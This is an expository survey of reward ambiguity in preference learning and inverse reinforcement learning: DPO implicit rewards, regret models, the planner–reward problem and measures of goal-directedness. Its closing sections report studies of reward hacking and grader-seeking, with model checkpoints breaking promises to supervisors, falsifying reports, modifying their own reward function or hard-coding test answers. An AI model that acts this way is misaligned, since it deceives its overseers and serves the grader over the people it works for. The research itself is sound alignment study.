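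Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-ratio and adjusts π until the formula fits the recorded choices. In a test on summarizing forum posts, an automated judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with a reward model and PPO.

The log-ratio, also called the implicit reward, depends on the reference model as well as on people's preferences. If the reference model gave the better answer a probability of 0.9 and the worse answer 0.1, their implicit rewards would be 0.07 and −0.93. The better answer's implicit reward is close to zero because the reference model already produced that answer most of the time.

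A negative implicit reward does not indicate a bad answer. The average implicit reward over the reference model's answers is −β times a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and has to fall below zero as the model changes. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use this in *From r to Q* to explain why the probabilities of preferred answers often fall during DPO training. Developers commonly prepare the reference model by training it on the preferred answers, so the average implicit reward over those answers has to fall.

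### The same log-ratio, token by token

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. One can therefore also describe the task as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. Transitions are deterministic, there is no discount, and the value after the final token is 0. With the KL penalty, the optimal values satisfy

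V\*(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s,a) + V\*(s′)]/β)

and the optimal model chooses token a with probability π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s,a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)]/β). Taking logarithms gives

β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

The right-hand side is the reward plus potential shaping, with the value function as the potential and γ = 1. The log-ratio for a token is therefore an advantage. For this kind of task, DPO's representative is the counterpart of the normal form.

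Suppose answers have two tokens, each "yes" or "no". The reward, given at the end, is 2 for "yes yes", 0 for "yes no" and 1 for either answer that begins with "no". With β = 1 and a reference model that picks each token with equal probability, V\* is 1.24 at the start, 1.43 after "yes" and 1 after "no".

| Token | Reward | Change in V\* | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" first | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
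| "no" first | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| "yes" after "yes" | 2 | −1.43 | 0.57 |
| "no" after "yes" | 0 | −1.43 | −1.43 |
| Either token after "no" | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The log-ratios for each answer add up to its reward minus 1.24, so they give the right preferences between answers. But they don't determine which token the reward followed. If the reward of 1 came immediately after an opening "no" instead of at the end, every log-ratio would be unchanged.

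Rafailov and colleagues looked at these token scores in a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The model gave low scores to the tokens with errors, and the other scores changed little. This example is hand-picked, but the scores behave as one would expect of advantages, which fall where an answer goes wrong.

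The derivation requires that people compare complete answers to the same prompt. If they compare unfinished answers, or fragments that start in different places, the values at the beginning and end no longer cancel, so log-ratios and rewards predict different preferences.

### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

It is also uncertain whether people choose between fragments by their summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that they choose by regret, which is minus the sum of the optimal advantages along the fragment. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The first fragment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the second uses two steps and also ends two steps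 further from the goal than it started. Most people would presumably prefer the first.

They tested this with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, where the reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Participants first learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of fragments. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal play more often when each training set had fewer than about 90 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal play.

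If people judge by regret, a developer who assumes they judge by summed reward learns the wrong kind of function. In the running example, a person comparing single steps in A would prefer staying 73% of the time if they judged by reward, but going 69% of the time if they judged by regret. A learner that treats the regret-based choices as evidence about rewards recovers the normal form, up to a constant.

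Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine what happens when learned advantages are mistaken for rewards. If the advantages are exact, using them as rewards does no harm in the original environment and speeds up learning. But the further training is unnecessary, since the agent could just pick the action with the highest advantage.

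The constant causes problems in tasks that can end. In the example with the goal, a step away has an advantage of −2 and the step back has an advantage of 0, so a round trip yields −2. Adding the same constant to every step doesn't change preferences between fragments of equal length. But if the learned function is 1.5 too high at every step, a round trip yields +1, and an agent that maximizes the total can circle forever. An agent that picks the action with the highest advantage at each step isn't affected.

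Knox and colleagues compared these two agents in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks, varying the number of preferences, the length of the fragments and the noise. The agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent would do better from whether any loop had a positive total and whether the optimal policy finishes the task. They recommend including fragments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 after it ends. Doing so moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

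When raters compare single answers to a prompt, it makes no difference whether they judge by reward or by regret. Both answers start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, so their regrets differ by exactly as much as their rewards. In a conversation, however, each reply is only one step. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of chat models have fitted scores to single replies and then trained the model as if nothing came afterwards, which is equivalent to using a discount of 0. If raters judge by regret, the scores are advantages that already include a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so picking the highest-scoring reply is correct without assuming a discount of 0.

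The comparisons can't show which reading is right, and the difference matters when a developer adds up scores over several turns. Raters compare replies to the same conversation, so a different constant could be added to the scores for each conversation without changing any comparison. Suppose replies to friendly messages happen to score 102 and 101, and replies to angry ones 2 and 1. A model trained on the total would learn to keep users friendly even if that made its replies much worse, although no rater expressed such a preference. Under the regret reading, a developer could remove the constants by subtracting the best score in each state. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the optimal policy if raters actually judge by reward.

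*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids reward ambiguity by not learning a reward. It assumes that preferences are based on regret and that the agent is a maximum-entropy agent. Such an agent's advantages are proportional to its log-probabilities, so the method can fit the policy directly to the preferences.

### Recovering rewards from trained models

Several groups have tried to infer the reward used to train a language model from the trained model itself. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model, they then fitted a new reward function that scored the trained model's outputs above those of the original model. The recovered functions distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with accuracies of 84% and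 89%, slightly better than the classifier used as the reward.

This shows that the recovered functions capture toxicity, but not that they match the reward used in training. If they were identical to that reward, they couldn't be more accurate than it. In a simpler test with sentences ending in a nice or nasty adjective, the recovered reward found 90% of the sentences it was meant to favour, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.40 with the true ranking.

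Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Their method has three stages:

1. Pair each output of the detoxified model with one from the original model, and assume a Bradley–Terry preference for the first. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a fixed network, and the result is a distribution over the weights.
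2. Add the data in rounds and check that the distribution narrows. Also check that it signals uncertainty on unfamiliar prompts and when irrelevant keywords appear.
3. Train the original model on the average recovered reward, and compare the result with training on the true one.

They report that the distribution narrowed and that the third stage reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

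The DPO derivation indicates the most the first stage could recover. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such pairs amounts to telling the two models' outputs apart. With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward, the best fit is a multiple of log(π/π_ref), plus any function of the prompt. If training reached its optimum, this is the true reward up to scale and shifts that depend only on the prompt. Bou and colleagues rule out the shifts by assuming that the reward depends only on the output. The width of their distribution therefore measures the ambiguity within the chosen family of rewards, and it can be narrow even if the family is wrong. Rewards in the same class all lead to the same trained model, so the third stage can't distinguish them either.

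*Learning from Failures* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for treating all pairs alike and gives extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward gets wrong. This can improve an estimate from limited data, but no weighting can distinguish between rewards that predict the same choices for every pair.

Other researchers read a reward directly from a model's logits, the numbers it converts into token probabilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that ordinary next-token training makes the logits an optimal soft Q-function if the training text comes from near-optimal experts. *LC-ERD* (2026) gives a version of the argument and concludes that pre-training builds a reward function into the logits. This "endogenous" reward is each logit minus the soft value of the next state.

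Adding 5 to all logits in one state does not change the token probabilities. It raises the reward recovered from the logits by 5 for every token chosen in that state and lowers it by 5 for the token that leads there, which is a case of potential shaping. The total recovered reward for an answer is the answer's log-probability plus a function of the prompt, so it ranks answers to the same prompt by how likely the model is to produce them.

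*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that training with log-probability as the reward biases a model towards trivial text, since the most probable token always scores highest. The paper corrects this by comparing a model specialized in the desired kind of writing with a general one, much as DPO compares a model with its reference.

### Equivalent in theory, different on new answers

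Since every reward class contains a log-ratio, an implicit reward can express any preferences that an ordinary, explicit reward model can. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two also learn the same thing from limited data. Both were trained from the same language models with the same data and loss. The explicit model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer.

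In one experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected answers disagreed, with four wordings of each. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of these answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed their ranking of the paraphrases.

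They then trained on real preference data, using six models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat prompts | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | New maths problems | 0.971 | 0.972 |
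| Maths | A different maths benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed but better when chat-trained models had to judge maths and code, a result that Razin and colleagues do not explain. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, reports an average score of 55.4 for the implicit reward of an eight-billion-parameter DPO-trained model and 70.0 for an explicit model of the same size. The two models had different training data, so this gap is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

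Razin and colleagues trace the problem with wording to how training changes the scores. Updating an explicit model raises the score of any answer whose internal representation is similar to the preferred answer's, and such answers tend to have similar meanings. Updating an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens at the expense of their alternatives, which can include synonyms. The researchers prove that, for one-token answers and fixed internal representations, an implicit model never does better than guessing on tokens absent from training.

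They also reject the explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. They trained both kinds of model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit ones 98.0%, yet the implicit models never produced a correct route. This is possible because the score depends only on the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. With β = 1, a correct route that the reference model would produce once in a trillion attempts only has to become 2.7 times as likely to score a full point above a wrong route whose probability hasn't changed.

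## What an agent can be said to optimise

A reward that someone infers from a model can predict the model's behaviour without being the reward that trained it, and neither reward may predict what the model does in a new situation. The statement "this agent optimizes R" can therefore make at least four different claims:

- R is the training reward, the number that the learning algorithm received.
- R is an explanatory reward, one that would make the observed behaviour optimal or nearly so.
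- R matches the agent's stored values, such as the entries in its Q-table.
- R describes a guiding goal, which the agent still pursues when circumstances change.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so a reward for reaching that end would explain the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right, so its guiding goal, if it had one, wasn't the coin. The agent's stored values can differ from both the training reward and the guiding goal, because they depend on whether the designer used shaping, and with the right potential they could be zero everywhere.

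### The argument for indeterminacy

Earlier results support an argument that an agent has no unique objective:

1. An agent's behaviour in one environment determines an explanatory reward only up to a class. For a Boltzmann-rational agent the class contains every shaped version of the reward, and for an optimal agent it is much larger.
2. Stored values can change while behaviour stays the same. Two Q-learners that acted identically stored 8 and 18 as the value of A, and values also depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment.
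3. A unique objective would have to be one member of the class, and something about the agent would have to single it out.
4. Neither its behaviour in that environment nor its stored values does so.

The third step is easier to dispute than the first two, which rest on theorems. Someone who also knows the policy, the dynamics and the discount can recover a unique reward from stored Q-values. For one of the two Q-learners, the rewards are 1, 0, 2 and 0. For the other, they are the shaped rewards 0, −10, 2 and 9. One could argue that the two therefore have different objectives, but this difference would never affect their behaviour.

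It seems more natural to treat the whole class as the objective, much as economists define a utility function only up to scale and an added constant. The argument then still rules out claims such as "the agent gets a reward for moving to B" or "A is worth 18 to the agent", but not the claim that going to B is better than staying in A by the agent's standards, because that holds for every member of the class.

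A robotics method shows what this leaves undetermined in practice. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) infer preferences from a diffusion policy. This network imitates expert demonstrations by starting from a random action and removing noise step by step. To do this, it estimates the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action, which indicates how to change the action to make it more probable.

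If the experts acted like maximum-entropy agents, log π(a|s) equals β times the soft Q-value minus a term that depends only on the state. That term vanishes when we take the gradient with respect to the action, leaving β times the gradient of the soft Q-function. Integrating this from one action to another gives β times the difference in their soft Q-values. The method therefore ranks actions exactly within a state, but it can't compare actions in different states because each state keeps an unknown constant c(s).

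The ranking is exact only if the network has learned the gradient exactly. If the error in the gradient is at most ε everywhere, the error in the difference in value between two actions is at most ε times the distance between them. An unrestricted network could also imply circular preferences, ranking one action above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Ji and colleagues prevent this by having the network calculate a single score for each action and taking the gradient of that score.

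The unknown constants can mislead an agent that maximizes the total score, as they can when chat replies are scored separately for each conversation. In the running example, if the scores are the advantages plus 5 in A, staying in A forever yields 4.2/(1 − 0.9) = 42, while going to B and staying there yields only 5. Ji and colleagues note that such constants generally don't amount to potential shaping. Their method subtracts a baseline in each state, which preserves information about which actions are better in that state but doesn't recover the comparison between states.

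### When the agent may not be rational

All this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which maps a reward to a policy. An observer with perfect knowledge of the policy knows p(R), but not p or R.

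The planner could even ignore the reward, so any reward is compatible with any policy. In the running example, five very different pairs all produce an agent that goes to B and stays there:

| Planner | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the return | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimizes the return | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
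| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always goes in A and stays in B, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose the true pair is in the top row, but a helper infers the rewards −1, 0, −2 and 0 and maximizes them. The helper will move back and forth between A and B forever, which earns a true return of 0, the lowest possible, instead of 18 or 20.

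A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, and this takes only a short program. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can also turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. They are therefore among the simplest possible explanations.
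3. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity. The pair that minimizes −R is therefore about as simple as the pair that maximizes R.
4. A realistic account of a person's planning needs a lot of extra detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore probably more complex than the last three pairs.

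The first three steps hold for programming languages that can express these basic operations briefly, though one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. If an account of someone's biases depends on such judgements, it contains information that the person's behaviour doesn't.

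For the agent, maximizing R and minimizing −R are the same computation, so it's debatable whether pairing a minimizing planner with −R describes a different agent. The sign matters once someone separates the reward from the planner, for example to train an assistant on the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

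### Three ways to narrow the possibilities

Skalse and colleagues showed that many uses of a reward function don't require it to be unique. Any planner-reward pair in the table, including the absurd ones, is enough to predict the agent's behaviour in the same environment. To find a good policy for a helper, the observer also has to be right about the planner.

Observing the agent in new environments can distinguish between rewards in the class, because shaped rewards that agree under one set of dynamics may disagree under another. If "go" in A stops working and the agent adapts by staying there, it can't be following the immediate rewards 0, 1, 1 and 0. This test works only if the reward and the planner stay the same across environments, and it never rules out the reversed pair. An agent that minimizes −R acts the same as one that maximizes R in every environment, so it would also switch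 to staying. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider this ambiguity worse than the kind that enough experiments can remove.

An assumption about planning can rule out the reversed pair. In the running example, suppose the agent must do better by its own reward than a random agent. This eliminates both pairs with negative rewards, whose agents get the lowest possible return, and the pair with zero reward, under which every policy is equally good. It doesn't eliminate the pair whose planner takes the highest immediate reward, because that pair treats whatever the agent does as what it prefers, so the agent never makes a mistake.

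Observations in one environment can rule out that pair only with a more specific assumption, such as which mistakes people tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want. They cite Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Normative assumptions need support from outside the observed behaviour. An observer who assumes that mistakes are random will take a repeated mistake for a preference.

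### Reward as a training signal

One might hope to avoid these problems by looking up the training reward, since the developer usually knows it. But the training reward need not be the agent's guiding goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes this case for policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In their simplest form, these adjust a network's weights θ after each action by

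θ ← θ + αG ∇log π(a|s)

where G is the return that followed and α is the learning rate. The return determines how much more or less likely the action becomes. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the return or to choose actions because of it.

Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. Early in training, the network's calculations concern trash and bins, so the rewards strengthen those calculations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no trained tendency to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and less trash would end up in the bin.

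Turner also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that aim at reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people don't primarily pursue it. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the reward-maximizing policy, but Turner argues that they don't apply here because they require an agent to try everything, including actions that would destroy it.

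In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that a sophisticated policy that chooses actions that lead to reward will tend to outperform one that aims to complete the task, so training should come to favor the reward-seeking policy. Steven Byrnes answers that exploration is incomplete, and that an agent that already prefers completing the task may avoid the experiences that would change that preference. Lukas Finnveden finds Byrnes's answer less convincing when reward and task differ slightly all the time, as with human ratings, because an agent could then nearly always get a little more reward by working out what the rater will like.

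What an agent can be said to optimise also depends on its algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. MuZero, for instance, chooses actions by searching for those with high predicted reward and value. Turner's argument is strongest for networks that map observations to actions without such a search.

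*Two notions of a goal* separates the success metrics that shape an agent during learning from the target states that the agent acts to reach. If training stops at deployment, the agent can keep pursuing its target states, but the metric no longer affects it. If the agent keeps learning, the metric continues to shape it while it pursues those states, which makes the two kinds of goal easier to confuse.

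In a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws one of the original arguments because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen calculations involving it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but distinguishes it from finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. When Anthropic tried to lead a model towards modifying its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter replies that recent models seem to aim to solve the task as scored, which is closer to the reward than to what people intended.

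### Measuring goal-directedness

A different approach asks how strongly an agent's behaviour points to a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. For a candidate utility function, they calculate the behaviour of maximum-entropy agents at every level of competence β and find the β that predicts the observed actions best. For a single decision, the score is

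max over β of the average of [log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions. The second term subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, and for a series of decisions one adds up the terms.

Suppose a mouse chooses between two directions and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives this move a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

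A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead, but that would settle the sign by convention, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't determine it. The measure also can't distinguish between rewards in a shaping class, because shaping leaves maximum-entropy policies unchanged, so all shaped versions of a utility function get the same score.

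MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff, where the agent's goal was a region of one to four squares. As the region grew, an optimal agent scored lower against the reward it was optimising, because reaching the goal by accident became easier. When the method instead searched for the utility function that best fit the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. Its behaviour therefore looked more directed at those squares than at the whole region its reward specified.

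The score also depends heavily on which variables the utility function can include. If the function can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function always rewards exactly what the policy does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal little. If the researcher omits the variable that the agent pursues, the score can be misleadingly low.

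Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through certain other variables, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for those variables as for the target. A mouse that can get food only by reaching a particular square looks at least as directed towards the square as towards the food. The score covers only the situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different places.

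In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They argue that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and that goals can be specified in ever finer detail. A tennis player might aim to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the same matches may fit both goals. They add that calculating such measures becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another. Abel and colleagues reach a similar view about agency in general. But once the variables and situations are fixed, the score is a definite number, just as a value function is definite once the MDP is fixed. One choice of variables can also be better than another for predicting what the agent does next.

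### Evidence from inside the model

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internal calculations might avoid some of these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt it, because very different networks can implement the same goal, and because a goal may partly lie outside the agent. A mouse could learn to look for something yellow and reliably find cheese without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tried to predict each network's task from its weights. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance.

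This is weak evidence about agents, because the small networks only sorted points into two groups and the classifiers used the networks' weights but not what the networks calculated on any input. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a language model's internal activations while it acts in an environment. Simple classifiers could recover the agent's apparent beliefs about its own position and the goal's location, as well as plans several steps long. Researchers can then judge an action against those apparent beliefs, which helps to tell a mistaken belief from an unusual goal.

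Information can be read from a network even if the network doesn't use it. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the information and seeing whether behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. Steering the model against its internal representation of a grader, the process that scores its work, changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

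### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, apply the same idea to a model's beliefs. A model that aims at what its developers intend and one that aims at what the grader rewards act alike as long as the two agree. To separate them, the researchers make them disagree:

1. Take two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that prefers one behaviour and, say, users who prefer the opposite. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
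3. Give both copies the same new tasks and compare how often each chooses the behaviour.

The result is the difference in log-odds between the two copies. The documents describe preferences but not how AI models act, so that the models can't simply imitate them. Both preferences must appear because, in earlier tests, models generalized from one authority to another. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style, and inferred that the leadership would want it too.

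Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open-weight model, trained one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this partly to the original model, which already favored the grader. Trends within one training run are therefore more convincing than the absolute size of a single gap.

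They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership or EU law on harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The trend was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so a growing tendency to follow whatever the documents describe doesn't fully explain the trend.

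In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The method also gave the expected result for models that others had trained to exploit flaws in their tests. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

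These results show that a model's beliefs about the grader can guide its choices in situations it wasn't trained on. The training reward and training behaviour couldn't establish this. The conclusion assumes that the documents changed little besides the intended beliefs, but Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other feature of the documents favours one authority. On some tasks, the models also seldom recalled the documents' content.

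The results also don't identify a single objective. A model might follow the grader because approval is its final goal, or because approval protects another goal, for instance by keeping developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since both lead to the same choices while the grader is watching. Turner defines a reward optimizer more narrowly, as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the promise test, the late checkpoint could satisfy the grader by finishing the task, so it never faced that choice.
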